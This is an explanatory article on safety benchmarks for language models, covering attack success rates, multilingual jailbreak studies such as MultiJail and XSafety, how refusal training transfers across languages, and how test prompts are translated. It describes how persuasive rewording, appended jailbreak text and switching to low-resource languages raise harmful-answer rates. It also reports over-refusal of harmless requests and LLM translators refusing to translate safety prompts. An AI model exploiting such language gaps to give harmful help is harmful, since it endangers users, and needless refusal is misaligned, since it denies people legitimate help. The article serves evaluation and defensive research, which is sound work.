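# Multilingual and persuasion-aware safety benchmarks for language models

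## What safety benchmarks measure

A safety benchmark measures how often a language model gives harmful help. It consists of a fixed set of requests that the model should decline, such as requests for help with fraud or violence, and a rule for scoring the answers. A tester sends the model these requests and counts the harmful answers. Developers use the results to find weaknesses, companies use them to choose between systems, and policymakers use them as evidence when they write standards.

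Most safety testing is in English. A 2025 survey by Röttger and colleagues, cited in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026), found that 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. The test requests also tend to be blunt, while chatbot users plead, explain themselves, mention their jobs and switch languages mid-sentence. A growing number of benchmarks therefore add other languages and more natural or persuasive wording. Understanding how ordinary benchmarks calculate their scores helps in judging whether these newer ones succeed.

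### The parts of a benchmark

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a large industry benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit association that develops tests for AI systems. The benchmark has the parts common to nearly all safety benchmarks.

A safety benchmark starts with seed requests, which are harmful requests that its builders can later translate or reword. AILuminate has 24,000 requests, half for practice and half for official grading. MLCommons keeps the official half confidential so that developers cannot tune a model to it. Each request belongs to one of twelve harm categories, including violent crimes, privacy, hate and self-harm, and a written standard for each category defines which answers are acceptable. For instance, an answer may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. The standard applies to the answer, and the request serves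 only as context, so a harmless reply to a shocking question counts as safe.

Software sends requests one at a time to the model under test, stores each reply, and passes the request and reply to a judge, which decides whether the reply breaks the standard. The judge can be a person, but for thousands of replies it is usually an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's answers. AILuminate combines several LLM judges and checks them against human ratings of a small sample. The last step is to turn the verdicts into a score for each category and an overall score.

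A plain request is a seed request stated with no attempt to persuade. A persuasive version asks for the same thing but adds a named persuasion technique, such as citing an authority. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give help that it would otherwise refuse. Persuasive versions and jailbreaks overlap but are not the same. The same message mentioning a profession is a jailbreak if the writer invented the profession to get past a refusal, but not if she mentioned it because it is true.

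Testers can compare wordings by keeping the seed request constant. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 seed requests to eight models in both plain and jailbreak form, and judged the answers to both by the same standard. The share of harmful answers rose from 11.08% for plain requests to 18.65% for jailbreak versions. Without the plain-request rate, a reader could not tell how much of the 18.65% was due to the rewording.

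### The attack success rate and its limits

The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests to which the model gives an answer scored as harmful:

ASR = harmful answers ÷ harmful requests

If a tester sends 300 requests and the judge marks 60 answers as harmful, the attack success rate (ASR) is 60 ÷ 300, or 20%. The other 240 answers may include refusals, in which the model declines to help, but also answers that are vague, off topic, or based on a misunderstanding of the request. This distinction matters more in languages the model handles badly.

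Papers use the term ASR differently. Maple and colleagues reserve it for reworded requests and call the figure for plain ones the baseline unsafe-response rate, whereas Krasnodębska and colleagues apply it to harmful requests generally. The lack of an agreed definition of success is a bigger problem. Maple and colleagues report that some studies count an attack as successful when the model does not explicitly refuse, while others require a substantive attempt at an answer, or an answer that actually fulfils the harmful aim. If 110 of the 300 answers above contain no refusal, 85 attempt the task and 60 give real harmful help, the ASR is 37%, 28% or 20%, depending on the definition.

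Even with the rule settled, an ASR of 20% doesn't measure how harmful the 60 answers were. They could contain general information found in any encyclopedia, or working instructions. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on such pass-or-fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for where they set the levels. Maple and colleagues offer one workable scale. They give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how much practical help it gives, because a model can condemn an act and then explain how to commit it.

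The number also does not reflect how often people make such requests. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying the share of requests that a model does not refuse by the share of real conversations in which the topic comes up. For Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, they use similar refusal rates of 97.8% on self-harm and 95.1% on hate. Self-harm makes up about 0.05% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, and hate about 0.14%. The estimated exposure is therefore roughly 1 per 100,000 conversations for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hate. This difference shows why a benchmark with equal numbers of requests per category cannot forecast harm. The method is crude because it treats every answer that is not a refusal as harmful, and a builder working in Bengali or Swahili would need prevalence figures for that language, which may not exist.

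ASR also depends on the quality of the seed requests. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, inspected ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities from a published jailbreak study. They judged that complying would clearly violate the provider's policy in one case, while seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless. A high ASR on such a set mostly measures a model's willingness to answer ordinary questions.

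Chance also affects the result. If the 300 requests were a random sample of a larger population, the 95% margin of error around 20% would be about 4.5 percentage points either way. For a category with only 30 requests, it would be about 14 points, which is larger than many of the differences between languages that people want to report. Benchmark requests are rarely a random sample, so these margins are a minimum.

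Finally, a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so the model with the lowest ASR may also be the least useful. ASR should therefore be reported alongside a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

### How models learn to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents in many languages, and so acquires knowledge of subjects such as chemistry, law and some Bengali grammar. Developers add most of its tendency to refuse requests afterwards.

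*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trains models to respond to safety-related requests. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers. OpenAI produces these by showing a model the request and the relevant safety policy, then removes the policy from the training example so that the new model has to apply it from memory. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a separate system scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For earlier models, the score depended on whether the model had refused when it should.

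That kind of training makes a model's behaviour depend on how a request sounds. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technical question phrased neutrally but refused outright when the same question was phrased slightly more suspiciously. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to a method it calls safe-completions, in which the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, while a safe partial answer can still score well. Yuan and colleagues report that this improved safety on ambiguous requests. However, *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark that varies the apparent purpose of otherwise identical tasks, still found models whose behaviour flipped under minor paraphrases.

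Translating a request changes it much more than paraphrasing does. According to Mustafa and Wu (2026), in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, models get their multilingual ability mostly from pretraining, while safety training uses far fewer languages and is predominantly in English. A model may therefore know enough Bengali to answer a harmful question but have seen few examples of refusals in Bengali. Whether its English safety training carries over depends on whether it represents the Bengali request similarly to the English equivalent. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that it does, since models' internal representations often separate harmful and harmless requests poorly in languages other than English.

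Krasnodębska and colleagues tested the transfer directly. They started with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, from which other developers had removed the refusal behaviour. They retrained both models on pairs of answers to harmful requests, each with a refusal to prefer and a harmful reply to avoid. Some runs used only English pairs, and others used all twelve languages in the study. In the six lower-resource languages (Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian), the larger model's average ASR was 68.69% before retraining. It fell to 9.06% after training in English alone and to 0.77% after training in all twelve languages.

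Most of the refusal behavior carried over from English, but the remaining failures were uneven across languages. After English-only training, the larger model still gave harmful answers to 19.80% of requests in Slovenian, compared with 0.05% in English. The paper concludes that training in English alone is not enough, but for its smaller model, English-only training did better than twelve-language training in the same six languages, with an ASR of 3.29% against 5.98%. The twelve-language runs also had twelve times as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of more languages from the effect of more data. All six languages are official languages of the European Union and have more digital text than many languages in Africa or South Asia, so the experiment provides little evidence about languages with less text.

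Other results vary just as much. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports attack success rates for models given safety training only on high-resource languages. On AdvBench-x, a multilingual test set, the rate was 1.16% for Google's Gemma-2-9B and 5.88% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. The same Qwen model reached 23.39% on MultiJail, another multilingual set. Whether English refusal training carries over to other languages depends on the model, the language and the requests in the test.

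Outsiders often cannot tell what training a commercial model has had. In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) looked at 24 highly ranked models with published technical reports. Twenty supported many languages, and five of the reports mentioned multilingual safety training and testing. Some developers may do this work without reporting it, which is another reason to measure the safety of the models themselves.

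### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training, however many people speak it. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) examined 150 papers and found limited consensus on what qualifies as low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) objects to treating the shortage as a property of the language, since it can change.

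Mustafa and Wu distinguish data scarcity, a shortage of training data, from evaluation scarcity, a shortage of tests. The distinction is useful to benchmark builders because a language can have one shortage without the other. Bengali has about 230 million native speakers, yet researchers commonly class it as low-resource because comparatively little Bengali text is available in digital form. However, it is now among the languages best served by tests, including recent benchmarks written in Bengali instead of translated from English. The Indigenous languages of the Americas and the languages of Central Asia and much of sub-Saharan Africa still largely lack such tests. Mustafa and Wu add a third shortage, of institutions, which include research groups, trained annotators and communities with a say in the design. Arabic, Indonesian and Bengali have good coverage largely because somebody invested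 in it.

What a new benchmark can contribute depends on whether a language lacks training data or safety tests. Where training data is scarce, testers should expect models to understand requests poorly as well as fail to refuse harmful ones, and will need to distinguish the two problems. Where tests are scarce, even a small set of well-written requests is useful. Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks that Mustafa and Wu reviewed focus on low-resource languages, so a benchmark that covers many languages may not include low-resource ones.

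### Whom the requests stand for

Each request in a benchmark is written as if an imagined user had sent it, and builders do not always say who that user is. At least three kinds of user are worth distinguishing, because they would write differently and deserve different answers.

A determined attacker wants a particular harmful answer and keeps trying until they get it, so the number of attempts matters as much as the wording. If a request has probability p of success on one attempt, the probability of at least one success in K independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% probability of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. An attack success rate (ASR) that counts the best of many attempts may fairly describe this attacker's chances, but it is not comparable to an ASR from single attempts.

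An ordinary person with a harmful aim asks once or twice, in whatever language comes naturally, and may add an excuse. AILuminate (Ghosh et al.) has two similar user types: "naive" users, who ask straightforwardly, and "knowledgeable" users, who know a little about safety rules and offer a misleading context. It explicitly excludes expert attackers who refine a prompt over many rounds. Both types are malicious or vulnerable users, so the test includes nobody with a good reason for asking.

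People with legitimate aims may also argue for their requests. A nurse who asks about dangerous doses may say where she works, and a journalist may explain that he wants to understand a fraud in order to report on it. Such messages cite authority and give reasons, as persuasive versions of harmful requests do, and the model cannot check either story. Yuan and colleagues use the text alone to label requests as benign, malicious or dual-use. Dual-use requests seem legitimate but could lead to harm if answered in enough operational detail. They propose judging the answer by what it would enable, regardless of who is asking. This works well when the detail is too dangerous to give anyone, but less well when a professional needs detail that a stranger should not have. In those cases, benchmark designers have to state which answer they count as correct.

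The requests in a benchmark depend on whether it simulates a determined attacker or an ordinary person. An attacker's requests can be as strange as the technique requires, while an ordinary person's have to resemble what people actually write in the language being tested. If a benchmark contains persuasive harmful requests but no honest ones that use the same arguments, a model can score well by refusing every request that comes with an explanation. Maple and colleagues warn of a similar shortcut, in which a developer trains a model to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

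## Why plain requests in English are not enough

The fairness argument for testing in more languages is that a person who writes to a chatbot in Bengali should have the same protection as one who writes in English. The security argument is that attackers can choose which language to use, so a weakness in one language weakens the safeguard for everyone. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, made the same distinction between unintentional cases, in which people get harmful answers simply by using their own language, and intentional ones, in which somebody exploits the weakness.

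Fairness matters more as governments and health services adopt chatbots. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in the West. A health test translated from English may leave out the questions that Indian users have about it. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that, in Hausa, a major language of West Africa, recommended toxic local products as safe. An English benchmark is unlikely to mention those products, so the failure would not affect the model's score.

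The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, applies the security argument to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyberattacks. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that not all attackers work in English. Some technical knowledge also exists mainly in other languages, so a test in English may underestimate what a model can help someone do.

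Fairness and security require different scores. For fairness, a builder needs the rate of harmful answers for each group of speakers, and may give more weight to larger groups. For security, the language with the highest rate of harmful answers matters most, however few people speak it, because an attacker needs only one language that works. Publishing a separate result for every language serves both purposes.

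Both arguments also apply to wording. People with a harmful aim may add reasons and excuses, and attackers can choose their phrasing as freely as their language. Plain requests in English test a model under the conditions closest to most of its safety training.

### The first multilingual benchmarks

Most of the early numbers come from two benchmarks published in 2023. Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) built one of them, XSafety, in *All Languages Matter*. It covers 14 types of risk in English, Chinese, Spanish, French, Bengali, Arabic, Hindi, Russian, Japanese and German. They took 200 prompts for each type, nearly all from a Chinese dataset, and removed those tied to Chinese culture. They ran the prompts through Google Translate and paid professional translators to correct the output twice. The translators changed 15.5% of the prompts in the first round and 3.4% in the second. XSafety has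 2,800 prompts in each language.

Deng and colleagues built MultiJail from 315 English prompts, 300 of them from a collection of harmful requests published by Anthropic and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Native speakers translated all 315 into nine languages. The team chose three languages at each of three resource levels, which it defined by a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages:

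- **High-resource (above 1%):** Chinese, Italian and Vietnamese
- **Medium-resource (0.1% to 1%):** Arabic, Korean and Thai
- **Low-resource (below 0.1%):** Bengali, Swahili and Javanese

Both teams machine-translated the models' answers into English and had an LLM judge them. They report the percentage of all answers that the judge marked unsafe, which is close to the attack success rate (ASR) defined earlier. In both papers, "ChatGPT" means a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

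| Benchmark and model | English | Average of other languages | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSafety, ChatGPT | 1.0% | 15.9% | 37.4% |
| XSafety, PaLM-2 | 10.3% | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XSafety, Llama 2 | 14.6% | 23.6% | not supported |
| XSafety, Vicuna | 6.0% | 33.4% | 81.6% |
| MultiJail, ChatGPT | 0.63% | 10.19% | 28.25% |
| MultiJail, GPT-4 | 0.95% | 5.96% | 12.7% |

Every model tested in XSafety did worse outside English. The benchmark's judge was right in 88.5% of the 1,400 cases that human annotators checked, so judging errors could account for a difference of one or two points between French and German. The gap between English and Bengali is far too large for that explanation, and MultiJail found a similar gap with different prompts and a different judge.

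In MultiJail's best-known result, models gave harmful answers about three times as often in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones (14.92% against 4.34% for ChatGPT, and 10.16% against 3.60% for GPT-4). Bengali accounts for much of this gap. ChatGPT's average for the other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, is about 8.3%, which is below its 11.32% for medium-resource languages. GPT-4's average for the same two is about 8.9%, still more than double its high-resource rate. A pilot test in 30 languages gives the trend more support, since ChatGPT's rate rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to 55% in low-resource ones. However, the pilot used only 15 prompts, all machine-translated and written to defeat safeguards. The 2023 evidence is therefore stronger for a gap between English and other languages than for a steady decline in safety as a language's resources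 shrink.

XSafety also shows that comparing models by their average score or by their worst language can change which one looks safer. Yong and colleagues recalculated its results as the share of harmless answers. ChatGPT averaged 85.56% and PaLM-2 averaged 82.17%, but ChatGPT scored 62.6% in its worst language and PaLM-2 scored 70.1% in its worst, so a buyer concerned about attackers should have preferred PaLM-2.

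Deng and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains by trying several languages, counting a request as successful if it produced a harmful answer in any of them. GPT-4's rate rose to 27.30%, from an average of 5.96% per language. If the results in the nine languages had been independent, the rate would have been about 42%, so the same requests tended to produce harmful answers in more than one language.

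They also repeated the test with a published English jailbreak text added to each prompt. GPT-4's rate in English went from 0.95% to 28.25%, and its average in the other languages went from 5.96% to 40.71%. The wording had a much larger effect than the language, and the combination was worse than either alone. The difference between high-resource and low-resource languages also shrank, perhaps because the jailbreak text influenced the model's response more than the language did. A benchmark that varies only the language or only the wording would not have shown this interaction.

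### Whether the gap persists

The models in those tests are now three years old. More recent results disagree, largely because they cover different models and different languages.

The most encouraging result comes from *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), which tested four models on 190 harmful behaviours with parts of the prompt in Spanish or Chinese. GPT-5.4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller recent models, refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of the requests in all nine configurations, a difference of about four requests. But the result does not extend to Somali or Zulu, because Spanish and Chinese are among the best-resourced languages.

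Results for low-resource languages are much worse, at least for small open-weight models. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compares refusals of 100 harmful prompts in English and Somali. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B refused all of them in English but only 7% in Somali. The refusal rate fell from 83% in English to 5% in Somali for Aya-23-8B, from 96% to 25% for Qwen-2.5-7B, and from 100% to 60% for Gemma-2-9B. The gap is clear for all four models despite the small sample. However, these models are older and much smaller than the leading commercial systems, and they may have failed to refuse some Somali prompts because they misunderstood them.

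*AfriGuard* (2026) reports a similar pattern across African languages. The models it tested seldom refused unsafe prompts in most of these languages, with Amharic and Swahili among the few exceptions, and refused the same prompts more often in English. The size of the measured gap depended on the refusal detector. The project's own detector found more refusals in the African languages than the baseline detector did, possibly because it could process long answers in full.

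Needless refusals can also vary by language. *HealMed* (2026) asked models medical questions in nine languages and counted explicit refusals. The older GPT-4o refused 2.00% of the questions in Zulu, 1.50% in Swahili and none in English. GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% overall, or about two answers in 3,600. However, a low refusal rate on ordinary medical questions in Zulu doesn't show whether a model would decline dangerous ones.

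Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed 50 studies of low-resource languages and concluded that the safety gap persists. Much of their evidence comes from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and open models of a similar age, so it is better evidence that the gap exists than of how large it is now.

Developers could settle whether their own models are less safe in some languages by publishing results for each language. Overall results are not enough, because a model can do well overall and still have a serious weakness in one language. Anthropic, for example, says Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests", which doesn't show how the rates vary by language. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in each of nine languages and 20% in a tenth, its average across the ten is only 2.9%.

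Yong and colleagues found that few technical reports described multilingual safety work, but they covered only models available by 2025, and developers may report differently on newer ones. Readers can check a newer system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and risks, for the rate in each language, the number of prompts behind it, and whether people or software translated them.

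On this evidence, the gap persists in small open-weight models and low-resource languages, but at least one recent commercial model shows almost no gap in Spanish and Chinese. *SomaliBench Eval* does not test frontier models, and *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* does not test a low-resource language, so neither shows how safe today's strongest models are in Somali.

### What researchers have studied

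The evidence is thin partly because safety researchers mostly study English. Yong and colleagues searched the conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in language technology, for papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract. They read nearly 300 and discarded 28% as unrelated to language-model safety. Among the rest, the number of English-only papers rose from 6 in 2020 to 118 in 2024, while the number covering any other language rose from 1 to 35.

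The paper describes a widening gap between English-only research and research on other languages. The difference did grow in absolute numbers, from 5 papers to 83, but English-only work made up about 76% of the papers in 2023 and 77% in 2024. Research on other languages is therefore growing about as fast as research on English, from a much smaller base.

These counts also overstate the attention smaller languages receive, because researchers seldom study them individually and usually include them in large multilingual comparisons. Afrikaans, for example, appears in a single paper that covers about 30 languages, which leaves little room to examine how people use Afrikaans or what harms matter to its speakers. Even Chinese, the second most studied language, appears only about a tenth as often as English. Half of the English-only papers never state which language they studied, so a reader could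 easily assume their findings apply to every language.

In *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026) reviewed 43 studies published between June 2021 and June 2025, whose datasets covered 111 languages. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets, French in 19 and Italian in 18, while Burmese, Nyanja and Tagalog appeared in one each.

The imbalance is just as clear by language family. About 85% of the datasets include an Indo-European language, but fewer than 11% include a Dravidian one, such as Tamil or Telugu. The team also sorted languages into six classes by their digital resources. Nearly 90% of the datasets include a language from the best-resourced class, and 7.7% include one from the least-resourced. Both measures overstate coverage, since a dataset with 20 languages counts towards a family or class even if only one of them belongs to it.

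Wording also receives little attention. Only 30% of the datasets explicitly state that they contain adversarial examples, such as jailbreaks. Many papers do not mention adversarial examples at all, so readers often cannot tell whether a low rate of harmful answers reflects a safe model or an easy test. The review acknowledges that its search probably missed datasets for low-resource languages.

### What institutions ask for

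The Frontier Model Forum makes the most specific recommendations, in a July 2026 brief. It advises developers to hire native speakers with expertise in the dangerous subject, check each LLM judge separately in every language, and report results by language, type of harm and method of questioning. It also advises against relying solely on machine-translated English benchmarks or a single overall score.

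The Forum also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately. Commercial chatbots often have classifiers, separate filters that screen requests and answers. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer in Thai, the model may have failed to refuse, the classifier may have failed to catch it, or both. The developer has to know which in order to fix it.

Some of this advice is specific to CBRN and cyber risks. For these, the Forum wants tests of uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone do beyond what they could with their existing resources. Testers need a baseline in each language, because Korean and English speakers can find different things through a web search. They also need to keep the prompts secret, since the prompts may contain dangerous information and each additional translator or translation service could leak them. A benchmark of fraud or hate speech can adopt the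 advice on judges and reporting without most of these precautions. The brief is guidance from an industry body and contains no new measurements of how Forum members' models perform.

At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the Indian government announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture India's AI Trajectory From Consensus to Capability* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Cohere among the participants, along with Indian developers such as Sarvam AI and BharatGen. Nolan (2026) reports in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that the companies agreed to publish anonymised information about how people use their systems and to strengthen testing in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, especially in the Global South.

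The commitments are voluntary. Nolan says the language pledge aims to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets. A company could arguably keep it by testing whether a model gives good farming advice in Marathi, without counting harmful answers. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, complained that the official outcome left out many dangers that delegates had discussed. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the pledge but worry that it could become a box-ticking exercise. They want companies to publish detailed results periodically and let independent researchers run their own tests. Publication would matter most to benchmark builders, who could then see which languages still lack evidence.

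Language coverage has grown slowly even at MLCommons, which has industry backing. As of July 2026, according to the Frontier Model Forum, its AILuminate benchmark assessed models in English, French and Chinese, with plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. All three current languages are high-resource. Tamil would be particularly useful because few datasets include any Dravidian language.

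### Cost, coverage and English as a proxy

The cost of translating a benchmark can be modest, though cost is the simplest objection to adding languages. Wang and colleagues paid $3,000 for two rounds of professional proofreading on XSafety, or about 12 cents for each of the 25,200 prompts in its nine translated versions.

That figure leaves out the expensive parts of a good benchmark, which are adapting prompts to local institutions, running the models, and paying speakers of each language to check the judge. Costs rise further in technical fields, where the Forum asks for people with both native fluency and expertise in, say, biology, and a given language may have very few of them. Cost can therefore justify covering fewer languages well, but it doesn't justify covering only English.

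A related objection is that no benchmark can cover the more than 7,000 languages spoken in the world. This is true, and most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20. The Forum's reply is to divide languages into tiers:

1. Full testing for a set of high-priority languages, chosen by number of speakers, presence of likely attackers, diversity of language families and scripts, and available resources.
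2. Basic testing for additional languages.
3. A minimum safety floor for low-resource languages, together with targeted research.

The Forum does not specify how many languages or prompts belong in each tier, but a small test can still be enough for a floor. If a model gives no harmful answers to n requests, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 5% for 60 requests and 1% for 300. This assumes that the requests are a random sample and the judge is reliable. Sixty requests would expose a failure as large as Llama-3.1-8B's in Somali, but could not distinguish a 1% rate from a 3% rate.

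Tiers fit the fairness argument better than the security argument because they give the least testing to languages with the fewest resources. Safeguards may be weakest in those languages, which would make them attractive to attackers. The Forum recommends broader coverage for jailbreak tests because an attacker can use any language, even one with few ordinary users. A builder could first run a short test in many languages, then move any language with a bad result into a higher tier.

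The most serious objection is that English results may be a fair proxy for the safety of strong models. If a model understands Spanish as well as English and recognises the same harmful request in both, it should refuse both. This view fits GPT-5.4-mini's results and the finding by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani that refusal training in English alone removed most harmful answers in six other European languages. If it is right, the gap is a defect of weaker models and will close without special effort as models improve.

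English results are a poor proxy for safety in other languages because, in the available studies, they do not reliably rank models in the right order. In XSafety, ChatGPT was much safer than PaLM-2 in English (1.0% against 10.3% unsafe answers) but less safe in Bengali (37.4% against 21.9%). In the Somali study, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B both refused every English prompt, yet one refused 60% of the Somali prompts and the other 7%. English scores cannot distinguish between models once they are all perfect or nearly perfect.

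These counterexamples come from older or smaller models, so they don't refute the objection for the strongest systems of 2026. The objection may well be right for those systems in Spanish, French or Chinese. But a builder has to test a language to learn whether English is a good proxy for it, and a test of 60 or 300 requests costs little compared with the harm a wrong assumption could cause. If the results match those in English, the builder can test that language less often and spend the money elsewhere.

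### Choosing the languages

The Forum recommends choosing languages by speaker population, diversity of families and scripts, resource level, and threat. These criteria often conflict, so the choice depends on what a builder wants the results to show.

Wang and colleagues required languages with many native speakers, because unsafe answers in those languages could harm more people. They also required that current models could hold a conversation in the language, which avoids testing a model in a language it can't use. Builders should recheck this second condition as models improve, since a language that was unusable in 2023 may now have many users. Where available, the number of people who use chatbots in a language is a better guide than the number of native speakers.

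A test set in Spanish, French, Italian and Portuguese covers four languages but only one script and one branch of one language family. Replacing two of them with Arabic and Korean would test far more varied text for the same money. Results in one language also don't reliably predict results in a related one. After English-only training in the refusal-training experiment by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, the larger model failed about twice as often in Slovenian as it did on average across the six lower-resource languages, which included the related Slovak and Czech.

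A benchmark builder testing whether models are less safe in languages with less training data needs several languages at each resource level. MultiJail had three per level, and Bengali alone was enough to distort an average. A language's level can also depend on the model. Chinese exceeds 1% of Common Crawl and so counts as high-resource in MultiJail, but Wang and colleagues note that it made up only 0.13% of the training data for Llama 2. Web share is a reasonable substitute when developers don't disclose their training data, as long as the builder says it is one.

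For CBRN and cyber risks, the Forum suggests considering which regions have active attackers and which languages those attackers are likely to use. This information is hard to obtain, and attackers can use any language that translation tools support. Security tests therefore need to include some languages that would never be selected by number of speakers.

A benchmark builder in East Africa with money for two languages might pick Swahili and Amharic, which have many speakers and different scripts. *AfriGuard* names both as exceptions to the generally low refusal rates in African languages, so the benchmark could make a model look safer across the region than it is. Replacing one of them with Somali would cover fewer speakers but be more likely to reveal low refusal rates, and a short test in several other languages would help show how widespread the problem is.

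## Preparing test prompts in other languages

Translation puts an existing request into another language without changing its content. Transcreation also adapts the names, institutions and idiom to the target culture. In native authorship, speakers of the language write the prompts themselves, without a source text. Mustafa and Wu classified 37 benchmarks and found that 25 combined methods, 8 were wholly native-authored, 2 were wholly translated and 2 were wholly generated by software.

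Scores on translated prompts show whether a model treats the same request the same way in two languages. Prompts written by native speakers show how it handles the harms that speakers of one language actually encounter, but those harms may have no equivalent in other languages for comparison.

### Translation

The usual procedure is to translate an existing test set, by software or by hand, and have speakers of the target language correct the result. Each version keeps the identifier of its seed request. XSafety was built this way, and *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that more than 99% of a random 10% of XSafety's translations passed inspection.

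Parallel prompts, meaning versions of the same request in several languages, make results comparable across languages. If the Bengali and English prompts are unrelated, a higher attack success rate (ASR) in Bengali may only mean that the Bengali prompts were harder to refuse. Parallel prompts remove most of that doubt and also reduce the effect of chance.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 30 of 300 English prompts and 45 of 300 Bengali prompts, a difference of 5 percentage points. If the two sets of prompts are unrelated, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 5.3 points, so there may be no real gap. Now suppose both sets contain the same 300 requests, and 25 of them produced harmful answers in both languages. Only 25 requests then had different outcomes, 5 of them harmful only in English and 20 only in Bengali. The margin falls to about 3.2 points, so the difference is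 unlikely to be due to chance.

*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) reports comparisons of this kind in 11 languages. Llama-3.1-8B refused 97.5% of one set of unsafe prompts in English and 69.5% of the same set in Turkish.

A comparison like that depends on the quality of the translation. A translator can soften a threat, or turn a request for help with a crime into a question about how the crime happens. A language model used as the translator may also refuse to translate safety prompts, which is rarely a problem with other texts. Mustafa and Wu report that this happened with SafetyBench, a multiple-choice safety test in Chinese and English. ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe content and altered some unsafe answers, so the SafetyBench team switched to Baidu Translate, a commercial translation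 service.

This failure does the most harm when it goes unnoticed. If a translator refuses to translate the most dangerous requests and the benchmark's builder drops them, the translated set becomes milder than the original, and the model looks safer in that language than it is.

SafetyBench changed its translator but still removed its whole "Sensitive Topics" category, because Chinese and English answers to political questions diverged systematically. No translator could have fixed that, since the expected answer can differ between languages even when the question is translated perfectly.

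Al Sahili and colleagues designed their method to deal with refusals and omissions. They translated seven English test sets, five about safety or conversation and two about mathematics. They had an expensive reasoning model draft three sets of translation instructions, one stressing structure, one meaning and one fluency. They tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items and used the results to pick a cheaper model for the bulk of the work. They chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions that stressed meaning, which produced 68 valid outputs out of 70. GPT-5.1 produced 70, but its projected cost for the whole collection was about $145, compared with $97 for GPT-5-mini.

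Software then checked each translation for missing text and broken structure. Of the 6,820 translations expected across two of the sets, 978 failed. The team had another model retranslate these from the English original, because patching a faulty version could have preserved its omissions. After several rounds only four were missing, and the team recorded them instead of silently dropping them. The paper's headline figure of 99.94% coverage comes from this count.

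That figure describes only format. A later check found that 274 items, or 1.2% of the whole collection, had passed even though their main text was still in English. To look for changes in meaning, the team had Google's Gemma 3 label every prompt as harmful or benign without seeing its other versions. The translation's label matched the English original's in 92.6% of cases, and 6.7% of the prompts labeled harmful in English were labeled benign in translation.

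Part of that disagreement is Gemma's error, since it contradicted the original labels on about 11% of the English prompts. Its accuracy was at most 3.5 points lower on translations than on English, which suggests that translation changed the harmfulness of only a few percent of prompts. Given each translation beside its source, Gemma rated 99.6% as faithful, but language models tend to be lenient when judging translations. Bilingual people have not yet verified the collection, so a builder who uses it should have speakers of each language check a sample, starting with the prompts whose label flipped.

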